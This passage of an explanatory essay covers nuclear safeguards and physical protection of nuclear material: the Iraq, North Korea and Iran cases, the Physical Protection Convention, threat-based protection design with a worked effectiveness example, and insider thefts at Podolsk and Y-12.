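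Iraq also planned to divert the HEU that inspectors were counting. Soon after the invasion, its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract uranium from the reactor fuel and build one bomb by April 1991. The scientists would start after one inspection and try to finish before the next. Inspectors came in November 1990 and found the fuel in place. The IAEA estimated that a government could turn such fuel into bomb components within the six months between inspections. Coalition aircraft ended the attempt by bombing Tuwaitha in January 1991, but Iraq would probably have missed its deadline anyway, since it had not finished designing the weapon. The IAEA learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

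The next inspection would have exposed the missing fuel, and Iraq's leaders presumably knew this. But the threat of detection deters a government only if it still has something to lose, and by then Iraq was under a near-total trade embargo and its leaders expected to be at war within months. A bad report from the IAEA would have done them little further harm.

The IAEA had shipped all the HEU out of Iraq by February 1994, putting it beyond the government's reach. The agency could do this only because Iraq had lost a war it had started for other reasons.

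### North Korea: a false declaration and a way out

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial report, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It said it had produced this in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

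Inspectors in North Korea took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant to collect particles. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples gave several dates, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium on about three occasions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste should also have matched if they came from the same fuel, but they did not.

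Within months of their first visit, inspectors had shown that a government's declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American estimates went as high as one or two bombs' worth.

Two sites at Yongbyon seemed to hold reprocessing waste that might have settled the question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs showing that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites and refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider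 but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded the reactor's fuel, about 8,000 rods, in a way that destroyed the evidence inspectors needed to work out how much plutonium it had made earlier. Under a deal negotiated with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant from October 1994, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, breaking down in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after the samples had shown its declaration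 to be false.

Detection therefore helped, because without the mismatch in the samples there might have been no freeze. But the freeze depended on a bargain that North Korea could leave. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, when North Korea already had a bomb.

### Iran: old traces and a missing stock

Al-Monitor (2026) distinguishes two disputes about Iran, the older of which concerns uranium that Iran never declared. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over several undeclared locations (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium there, although Iran had cleaned some of the sites. The IAEA concluded that three of the locations had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early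 2000s. Iran kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018 and then moved it, and the IAEA does not know where. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The finding came about twenty years after the programme seems to have ended, far too late to count as timely detection.

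The other dispute concerns material that Iran produced openly. By 13 June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg, which the IAEA estimated from operating records. The stock contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each.

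Inspectors had watched this stock grow but could not stop it. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching, but that order lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal, before Iran built up this stock.

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections at once and withdrew its staff for safety by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo in September, it agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, and for a while it admitted them to undamaged plants but not bombed ones. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, after another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant.

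A solution seemed possible for a few weeks. On 17 June 2026, US President Donald Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium might be diluted on site while the IAEA watched. Trump declared it dead on 8 July.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, issued a further report on 13 November 2026. By then the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking material that it would normally verify every month, and had lost continuity of knowledge over it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near Isfahan. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex there, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen.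 They had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is. Iran had stopped following the rule on early design information in 2021, so the IAEA had no drawings of the plant.

### What "no conclusion" means

In the November report, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA cannot tell whether the uranium is lying untouched in a tunnel or is in a weapons workshop, or whether Iran has moved it to protect it from bombs. It would have to write the same sentence in each case, so the sentence is not an accusation. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the report in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), also told its readers that the report does not prove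 diversion. As of March 2026, the IAEA said that it had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme, according to a Reuters report cited in The Nation Thailand's *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue* (2026).

The sentence still has legal force. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, without having to prove that there was. The rule is sensible, because otherwise a government could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors out. The Board had already used the Article 19 wording on 12 June 2025, before the bombing began, so the war is not the only reason for it.

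Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of diversion. A government that had diverted its uranium would keep inspectors away, but so might one that feared another air strike.

A stock that inspectors cannot check may also be exposed to theft. Their monthly count would have revealed a missing container. Now only Iran could notice, and if some of the uranium is behind collapsed tunnel entrances, even Iran may not have a reliable count. A thief would need about 42 kg of the 60% material for one significant quantity, less than a tenth of the stock. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen any. If some did disappear, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a gang or the government had taken it, and the government would have good reason to blame a gang.

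### Could Iran let the inspectors in?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, denies that Iran has suspended its obligations and says that it cannot carry them out during a war, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. He says that blaming Iran confuses the victim with the aggressor.

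Iran also fears how the inspectors' information could be used, since a current list of where the uranium is could serve as a list of targets. Iranian officials accuse Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China jointly declared in November that full inspections would have to wait for an end to attacks and threats and for credible guarantees against new ones. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them.

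The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation". Grossi has offered to revisit the Cairo procedures and proceed in small steps. He has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, though this falls short of the condemnation Iran wants. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolutions, maintain in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, an American diplomat pointed out that the IAEA had kept working in Ukraine through what she called a worse war.

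Iran's argument is strong while bombs are falling and has some force for tunnels that an American president keeps threatening to hit, but it is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not damage. Bushehr also weakens the argument, because Iran reported attacks on that site in March and April 2026 and still admitted inspectors there at the start of June. Iran also owes the IAEA a written report on the damaged plants and their material, and it could send that report without letting anyone in. The fear of providing a target list applies to the report too, and Grossi's promises of confidentiality are unlikely to remove that fear while one of the states demanding the report is at war with Iran.

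### After detection

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board delayed reporting Iran for 15 months to give it time to change course. It made the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and both can veto any sanctions in the Council. The next day Russia's ambassador to the UN said that his country "won't allow" sanctions on Iran to be reimposed, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

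The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen this problem and devised a way around it, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China say the move was invalid, partly because the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018.

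Under snapback, no country could veto the return of sanctions on Iran, but vetoes could still obstruct their enforcement. A year after the committee that oversees the sanctions was revived, it had still not met. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor compliance. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Russia had ended the equivalent panel on North Korea with a veto in March 2024. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country, but in practice governments that want to enforce them do, while others can treat them as void.

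States with vetoes can also act without the Council. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors cannot provide that kind of prevention. But before the strikes they were in Iranian plants almost daily and knew the size of the most dangerous stock to within a few kilograms, and now they know nothing about its condition. Iran's government has also seen military action follow IAEA findings twice, while North Korea threw its inspectors out, built a bomb and suffered sanctions. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors is more dangerous than refusing them.

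Detection is most useful against a government that depends on trade and allies and has no protector on the Security Council, because exposure alone could do it great harm. Most countries under safeguards probably fit that description. If a permanent member of the Council is willing to veto action against a government, an IAEA finding mainly gives other states a reason to bargain, impose their own sanctions or go to war, and the IAEA has no say in which they choose.

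## How physical protection stops a theft

Unlike most governments, a thief has little to fear from being found out after the plutonium is stolen. Physical protection therefore has to stop the theft while it is happening, or convince the thief beforehand that an attempt would fail. The treaty on physical protection mostly assigns responsibility and defines crimes. Whether a particular vault is safe depends on timing and on how many attackers the guards have prepared for.

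### What the Convention requires

The original Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), has strict rules about criminals, but its rules about guards apply only to civilian material in international transport. A member must protect such material on its territory, ships and aircraft at levels set out in an annex. It may not export the material, or import it from a non-member, without an assurance that the shipment will have this protection for the whole journey. A country outside the treaty therefore has to promise protection to trade the material with a member.

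Each member's own law must also treat acts such as stealing nuclear material, embezzling it, obtaining it by fraud or demanding it with threats as serious crimes. Threatening to kill people with nuclear material is an offence in itself, so a letter like the one Orlando received in 1970 would be a crime even if the writer had no plutonium.

Suppose an employee steals 2 kg of plutonium from the vault in the earlier example and flies to another member country. That country must either extradite her or pass the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", even if she is not its citizen and the theft took place elsewhere. If the two countries have no extradition treaty, the second may use the Convention as one. It must also help recover the plutonium if asked, as far as is feasible under its own law, and ensure that it is returned. The first country must warn any others that seem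 to be concerned.

The Convention's rules on crime and recovery covered material inside a country from the start, so members had to pursue anyone who stole plutonium from a vault. For almost three decades, however, the Convention did not require them to protect the plutonium while it was stored there.

### What the amendment added

The 2005 amendment filled much of this gap by requiring each member to run a system of physical protection for civilian nuclear material in use, storage and transport, and for civilian nuclear plants (full text in Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2019). The system must guard against theft and sabotage, find and recover missing material, and limit the harm if sabotage succeeds. Sabotage here means a deliberate act against a plant or material that could endanger people or the environment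 through radiation.

The amendment also lists twelve fundamental principles, which members must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Several assign responsibilities. The state is entirely responsible for physical protection, and it remains responsible for an international shipment until another state properly takes over. It writes the rules, licenses plants, inspects them and punishes violations. The authority doing this work needs enough money, staff and legal power, and it should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder, usually the plant's operator, has prime responsibility for carrying out the protection.

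Under the remaining principles, the state should base protection on a current assessment of the threat and require more of it for material that is more attractive to thieves or could do more harm. An attacker should have to get past several layers of different kinds, so that one failure does not let them through. Plants need quality checks and rehearsed emergency plans. Everyone involved should give due priority to nuclear security culture, the beliefs and habits that determine whether staff take a threat seriously. The state should keep secret any details that would help an attacker.

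None of the twelve principles contains a number, so a country could probably claim to satisfy all of them with a modest fence. The annex with more definite requirements still applies only to international transport, so the treaty does not set a level of protection for plutonium stored in a vault. A government can turn instead to the IAEA's voluntary recommendations, INFCIRC/225. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, some agreements between supplier and buyer countries make these recommendations binding for the material supplied. A country that buys its fuel abroad may therefore face stricter requirements under its supply agreement than under the treaty.

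The amendment also requires members to punish new crimes: smuggling nuclear material across borders, sabotaging nuclear plants, and organising or knowingly helping a group to commit these offences. Suspects can no longer avoid extradition merely because their crime was political, which matters in terrorism cases. A country may still refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real purpose is to persecute the person for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.

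### What the treaty leaves out

The amended Convention excludes nuclear material kept for military purposes and the plants that contain it. This is a large omission, because most of the world's HEU belongs to military programmes. The preamble expresses an understanding that military material does and will receive "stringent physical protection", but no article requires governments to demonstrate this. The treaty also leaves the actions of armed forces in a war to the laws of war, so air strikes like those on Iran's enrichment plants do not count as sabotage under it.

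International inspection is not compulsory. The twelve principles call for each state to inspect its own plants. Members must send the IAEA their laws on physical protection, but they need not give anyone information that would endanger their security or the protection of a site. If a thief and the stolen material both stay in the country, the government does not have to report how the prosecution ended.

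Not every member of the Convention has accepted the amendment. It took effect only in May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). Two thirds of the parties had to ratify it first, and each country that joined only the original Convention in the meantime raised the number required. When the amendment took effect, 50 parties had still not accepted it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. By October 2025 the Convention had 165 parties and the amendment 138, according to Energy Jobline (2025), which left 27 yet to accept it. Only Liberia and Mongolia ratified the amendment in the year to June 2025, and at that rate the remaining 27 would take more than 13 years.

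### Three categories of material

The Convention sorts nuclear material into three categories, with the strictest protection for Category I. The uranium amounts in the table are for uranium-235 alone.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more (HEU) | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
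| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above natural but under 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium, has the same limits as plutonium. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is in Category II regardless of how much plutonium it contains. Its radiation helps protect it from theft, but this protection weakens as the fuel ages.

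When a shipment stops on the way, Category III material needs only a storage area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance, by guards or electronics, and a barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the country must also check the trustworthiness of everyone with access and use guards who are in close contact with an armed response force or its equivalent. Escorts must watch Category I material constantly while it is on the road. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has copied these levels word for word into its regulations, in *Appendix E to Part 73*. INFCIRC/225 uses the same three categories for its recommendations on material inside a country.

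Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for HEU. The treaty's table gives no reason for these thresholds, but there are good reasons to guard against thefts smaller than the amounts inspectors look for in a government's accounts.

A gang that steals 2 kg of plutonium from each of four plants has a significant quantity, even though no single plant has lost enough for a bomb. The gang could also buy what it lacks from other thieves. An IAEA inspector can add up one country's losses, but nobody can reliably add up what several gangs in several countries have taken. Taylor's lower figure suggests that the significant quantity is set too high. If it is, the error matters more with a thief than with a state, because there will be no annual inventory of the gang's plutonium to help correct it.

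Amounts of plutonium too small for a bomb can still do harm. Someone with 100 g could send a sample with a threat, and officials would have to take seriously the claim that there was more. He could also scatter the plutonium in a city. The contamination would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, but cleaning it up could be very expensive.

Fixed limits allow weaker protection for stores just below them. A store with 1.9 kg of plutonium is in Category II, so the treaty's levels would not require trustworthiness checks for its staff, yet five such stores together hold more than a significant quantity. A store with 1.5 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in HEU is also below both Category I limits, although the two together are more dangerous than 2 kg of plutonium. The American rules count each kilogram of plutonium as 2.5 kg of uranium-235 and add the amounts, which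 puts this mixed store at 7.75 kg, well above the 5 kg limit.

### The attackers a site must defeat

Engineers cannot say whether a wall is thick enough until they know what the attackers will bring. A wall that holds for ten minutes against a sledgehammer may last only seconds against explosives. The state therefore writes a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, weapons, tools and vehicles, what they know about the site, whether they are willing to die and whether an employee is helping them. A state might specify eight trained attackers with automatic rifles, explosives, a lorry and one accomplice on the staff. The site's operator designs defences to stop them, and the state's regulator checks the design against the same description.

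Writing this description of the threat is partly a political decision, because adding four attackers may mean hiring dozens of guards to cover every shift. A company that sells electricity therefore has a reason to argue for a smaller threat. The state can't ask for protection against everything, since no private company could hold off an army. The host government writes the description and does not include itself among the attackers.

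The state is responsible for stopping attacks beyond the design basis threat with police, soldiers and intelligence work, ideally before the attackers set out. US regulations, for example, don't require reactor owners to design against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or somebody else. States also differ in how they divide responsibility for attacks within the design basis threat. In Britain, an armed police force guards civilian nuclear sites. If a site's own guards are unarmed, they can do little more than watch and report until armed police arrive, so its walls have to hold for longer.

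The division works only if the state's forces can get there in time. Soldiers an hour away can do little to protect a vault that holds for five minutes, unless they have advance intelligence of the attack. So an attack slightly larger than the design basis threat may succeed even in a country with a very strong army.

The description also needs regular revision. A small drone can fly over a fence that would delay a person for half a minute and show attackers where the guards are. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records that the agency started a research project in 2025 on uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles, both as threats and as tools for guards.

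### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system has three jobs: detection, delay and response. Detection means noticing an attack and confirming that it is real. Delay means slowing the attackers with fences, walls, doors and locked containers. Response means getting enough guards to the right place to stop them. None of these is much use without the others, because thieves have time to get through even a thick wall if no alarm alerts the guards, and if nothing slows the thieves, the theft is over before the guards can respond to an alarm.

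Engineers combine the three in one measure:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means the guards arrive before the attackers have finished. Neutralisation means the guards then defeat the attackers by killing them, capturing them or driving them off. The probability of interruption depends mainly on sensors, walls and distances, and the probability of neutralisation depends mainly on numbers, weapons and training.

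A hypothetical plant has two sensors, one on the outer fence and one on the wall of the building. The fence sensor detects 80% of intruders. From the fence, the attackers need 300 seconds to get through the wall, open the vault and leave with the plutonium. The wall sensor detects 90% of intruders, but from there they need only 200 seconds. The guards take 240 seconds to arrive after either alarm.

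Guards responding to an alarm at the fence arrive with a minute to spare, but guards responding to an alarm at the wall arrive 40 seconds too late. The probability of interruption is therefore 80%, the chance that the fence sensor detects the intruders. If the guards win 80% of the fights they reach in time, the system's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and more than a third of such attacks would succeed.

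Now suppose the operator fits a stronger vault door, which takes the attackers 60 seconds longer to open. The fence alarm then leaves 360 seconds and the wall alarm 260, so either alarm comes in time. The attackers escape interruption only if both sensors miss them, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The probability of interruption rises to 98%, and effectiveness rises to 0.98 × 0.8, or about 78%.

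It matters a great deal where the operator spends its money:

| Change to the original plant | Alarms that are in time | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fence | 64% |
| A perfect wall sensor | Fence | 64% |
| 60 seconds more delay between fence and wall | Fence | 64% |
| A fence sensor that detects 90% | Fence | 72% |
| 60 seconds more delay at the vault | Fence and wall | 78% |
| Guards who arrive 50 seconds sooner | Fence and wall | 78% |

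A perfect wall sensor does not help here because its alarm still comes too late. Extra delay between the fence and the wall gives the guards more time after a fence alarm, when they already had enough, but no more time after a wall alarm. Delay helps only if it comes after an alarm that would otherwise be too late. Engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last point on the attackers' route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. In the original plant, this point is the fence, and the new vault door moves it to the wall.

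A saboteur is harder to stop than a thief because he does not need to get away. Suppose that 100 of the original 300 seconds are for carrying the plutonium out. Somebody who only wants to blow it up needs 200 seconds after reaching the fence, or 100 after reaching the wall. The guards arrive too late in both cases, so a plant that stops 64% of thefts stops no sabotage. With the stronger vault door, the fence alarm gives the guards 260 seconds, and effectiveness against sabotage rises from zero to 64%.

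### What the calculation assumes

These percentages are less exact than they look. The example treats every time as fixed, but guards are sometimes at the far end of the site and attackers sometimes fumble with a lock. If the guards take 240 seconds on half of all nights and 280 on the other half, the wall alarm in the improved plant comes early enough only half the time, and effectiveness falls from 78% to about 71%. The improvement depended on a 20-second margin, which a careful designer would want to increase.

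The example also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but one power cut or one accomplice in the alarm room could silence both. With a 10% chance of such a failure, effectiveness in the improved plant again falls to about 71%, however good each sensor is on its own. This is one reason for the principle that protection should have different kinds of layers.

Guards also have to believe the alarm. Wind, animals and bad weather set off fence sensors, so a guard normally checks a camera before sending anyone. When protesters cut through the fences at the American Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in 2012, guards there had grown used to false alarms. If guards wrongly dismiss one genuine alarm in ten at each sensor, effectiveness in the original plant drops from 64% to about 58%. The time they spend checking the camera also counts towards the 240 seconds.

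The attackers in the example take the route the designer expected. Real attackers would look for a better one, perhaps over the roof or through the delivery entrance. The plant is only as secure as its weakest route, so engineers calculate how effective the protection is on every plausible route and spend money on improving the weakest, though they can still overlook a route.

The probability of neutralisation is probably the least reliable of these numbers. It applies only to the attackers in the design basis threat, and a figure of 80% against eight attackers could be far lower against sixteen. The 78% figure is the chance of stopping an attack if one happens. It does not measure how likely an attack is, so it leaves out part of the value of a strong vault, which is that it deters most thieves from trying.

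### Mock attacks

Operators can test a fence sensor cheaply by having somebody climb the fence repeatedly. If the sensor detects all 29 climbs in a test, the operator can be about 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of climbs that use the methods tested. Laboratories can measure how long a wall or door would delay an intruder by attacking a copy of it with real tools and explosives.

Testing whether the guards would win is much harder. The usual method is a mock attack, or force-on-force exercise, in which a team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat and the site's guards try to stop them. Both sides usually carry weapons that fire lasers and wear sensors that register hits, and referees decide how long each barrier would have held. Meanwhile, a second shift of guards protects the real material. A 2005 US law required mock attacks at commercial nuclear power plants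 at least once every three years.

Mock attacks find faults that a calculation would not reveal, such as a radio that does not work in a stairwell or a guard who does not know which door to cover, but they are weak evidence of a site's percentage chance of stopping an attack. If a site wins three exercises out of three, its true chance of winning could still be 40%, since a site with that chance would win three in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is at least 80%, the site would need to win 14 exercises in a row. At one exercise every three years, that would take about four decades, and by then the guards, the weapons and the threat would all have changed.

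Mock attacks are also artificial. The guards usually know that one is coming, because a surprise attack on armed people could get somebody killed, so the exercise probably shows how they perform when alert and fully staffed. The mock attackers cannot use real explosives or drive a lorry through an occupied gatehouse, and the referees' decisions may make them weaker or stronger than real attackers. The guards' failure in a mock attack is therefore more informative than their success.

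### Inviting the experts

A government that wants an outside opinion can ask the IAEA for a mission from its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). A team of IAEA staff and experts from other countries reviews how the government carries out its treaty obligations and the IAEA's guidance, visits sites and gives advice, which the government is free to ignore. One team visited Japan's Mihama nuclear power plant in July 2024.

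The IAEA completed five of these missions in the year to June 2025, compared with 3,000 or more safeguards checks in the field in 2024. A mission may take two weeks and an inspection a day, but the gap is still large. If five missions a year went only to the 20 or so countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, each could have one every four years. But the IAEA can't choose the countries, because it sends missions only where governments ask for them.

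The IAEA announces each mission in a press release, subject to confidentiality agreements with the government. The public therefore learns that a team visited, and perhaps its general impression, but usually not the specific weaknesses it found. The IAEA also advises governments on their laws, again on request. In the same year it helped 13 countries, including Viet Nam, Ecuador and Fiji, to draft laws and regulations on nuclear security.

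### Why states guard their own material, and why outsiders worry

National responsibility is easier to justify for physical protection than for safeguards. The government is usually one of the victims of a theft, because the thief could use the plutonium against its cities and the loss would embarrass it badly. It also has the police intelligence that Coleman thought fully effective protection needs. When an alarm sounds, the guards have four minutes, which is too short to consult the IAEA.

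There is also a good case for secrecy. A thief who had the figures for the example plant would know that only the fence sensor mattered, and exactly how long he had. He would put all his effort into crossing the fence unnoticed and then ignore the alarm at the wall. Publishing the figures would make the plant less safe, even if it reassured the neighbours.

A bomb made from stolen plutonium may go off in a different country from the one that lost it, so a government that saves money on guards passes part of the risk to others. Those countries have good reason to complain, because they can't check how well it guards its plutonium. They can read its laws and learn that it has invited a mission to review its security, but they can't tell from either whether the cameras work. Secrecy that hides a weak fence from thieves also hides it from anyone who might press for a better one, so the weakness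 may come to light only after a theft.

Inviting a mission is some evidence of good faith, but it would be unfair to read much into a government's choice. Governments that know their sites are bad may be the least likely to invite a mission, while others may invite one because they want help. Parties to the amended Convention will meet in Vienna in April 2027 to review it for the second time. They could agree to more regular missions or to share more of the results in confidence. Compulsory inspection is much less likely, if Findlay is right to call it a non-starter. For now, a country mostly has to rely on its neighbour's own assurances that the neighbour's plutonium is safe from thieves.

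## Insiders and nuclear security culture

The vault in the earlier example has two sensors, a strong door and guards who arrive in four minutes. An employee with authorised access can get past all of them. Her pass takes her through the fence and the wall without setting off an alarm, she can open the vault because her job requires it, and the guards see nothing to respond to. The 78% chance of stopping a gang does not apply to her. She also has far more time than a gang, which must finish within minutes. She can take a few grams a week and stop whenever somebody seems suspicious.

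An insider may have authority as well as access. A supervisor can send a guard to another building or sign a form that records a full container as empty. After a few years, an insider also knows which camera is broken and which scale reads low.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are clear. In the other cases, nobody had noticed that anything was missing, which also suggests that insiders were involved. Insiders may dominate this record partly because fences deter outsiders from trying.

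### Kinds of insider

A passive insider only supplies information, such as when the guards change shifts. An active insider takes part in the crime, for example by disabling an alarm or removing plutonium. Active insiders may be violent or non-violent, and the non-violent ones give up if confronted. The two bodyguards who killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 were violent insiders, and one of them was her personal favourite. Guards are a particular worry because they have weapons and know the defences, and hiring more of them adds possible insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.

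Any of these people may be acting under coercion. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of two managers who had to work together to open the vault. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell a willing insider from a coerced one.

The threat an insider poses also depends on rank. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, distinguishes maintenance workers who stay outside the protected area, operators who work within it, and senior operators who can reach the most sensitive equipment and the nuclear material. A maintenance worker may need an accomplice to steal material, but a senior operator may not.

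### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He weighed HEU, recorded it and handed it out to research teams. He described his theft in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong. In 1992 Russian prices were rising much faster than his pay. Between May and September that year, while his colleagues were out smoking, he filled small vials with uranium enriched to 90% and took them home in his pocket or bag. He kept the powder in a jar on his balcony. Investigators later weighed it at 1,538 grams.

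The plant expected to lose up to 3% of its uranium in spills and residues. Smirnov worked carefully, lost less than that and kept some of the difference. Camp estimates in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that Smirnov made 25 to 30 removals and took about 1% of the plant's material. If so, the plant had roughly 150 kg, and its loss allowance would have covered about three times what he stole. A government can hide a diversion in material unaccounted for (MUF) in much the same way.

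The police caught him by chance. On 9 October he went to the railway station with the uranium in lead-wrapped containers, planning to look for a buyer in Moscow. He stopped to greet some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries, and the police arrested the whole group. He had hoped to make $500 at most and buy a refrigerator and a stove. A court gave him three years' probation, although according to Frontline he could have received ten years in prison.

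Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation. The uranium contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, or one eighteenth of a significant quantity. At the same rate, Smirnov would have needed more than five years to collect enough for a bomb, but a buyer could have combined his uranium with other thieves' material.

People at Luch valued their work. Smirnov described an elite plant where whole families had jobs and nobody imagined such a theft. "Who would suspect me?" he asked. His colleagues' trust helped him, and Camp recommends a stronger security culture, among other measures. But the books showed no discrepancy for a vigilant colleague to find, and the plant had no radiation detectors at its exits. A second person in the room and a tighter loss limit would probably have done more to stop the theft than a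 change of attitude.

### Y-12, 2012

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They hammered and poured blood on the outer wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for thousands of weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The sensors at Y-12 detected the protesters, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that a fixed camera covering the stretch of fence where they broke in had been out of service for about six months. One officer used a movable camera instead, against the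 rules, and missed the protesters although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the protesters hammering thought it was maintenance work.

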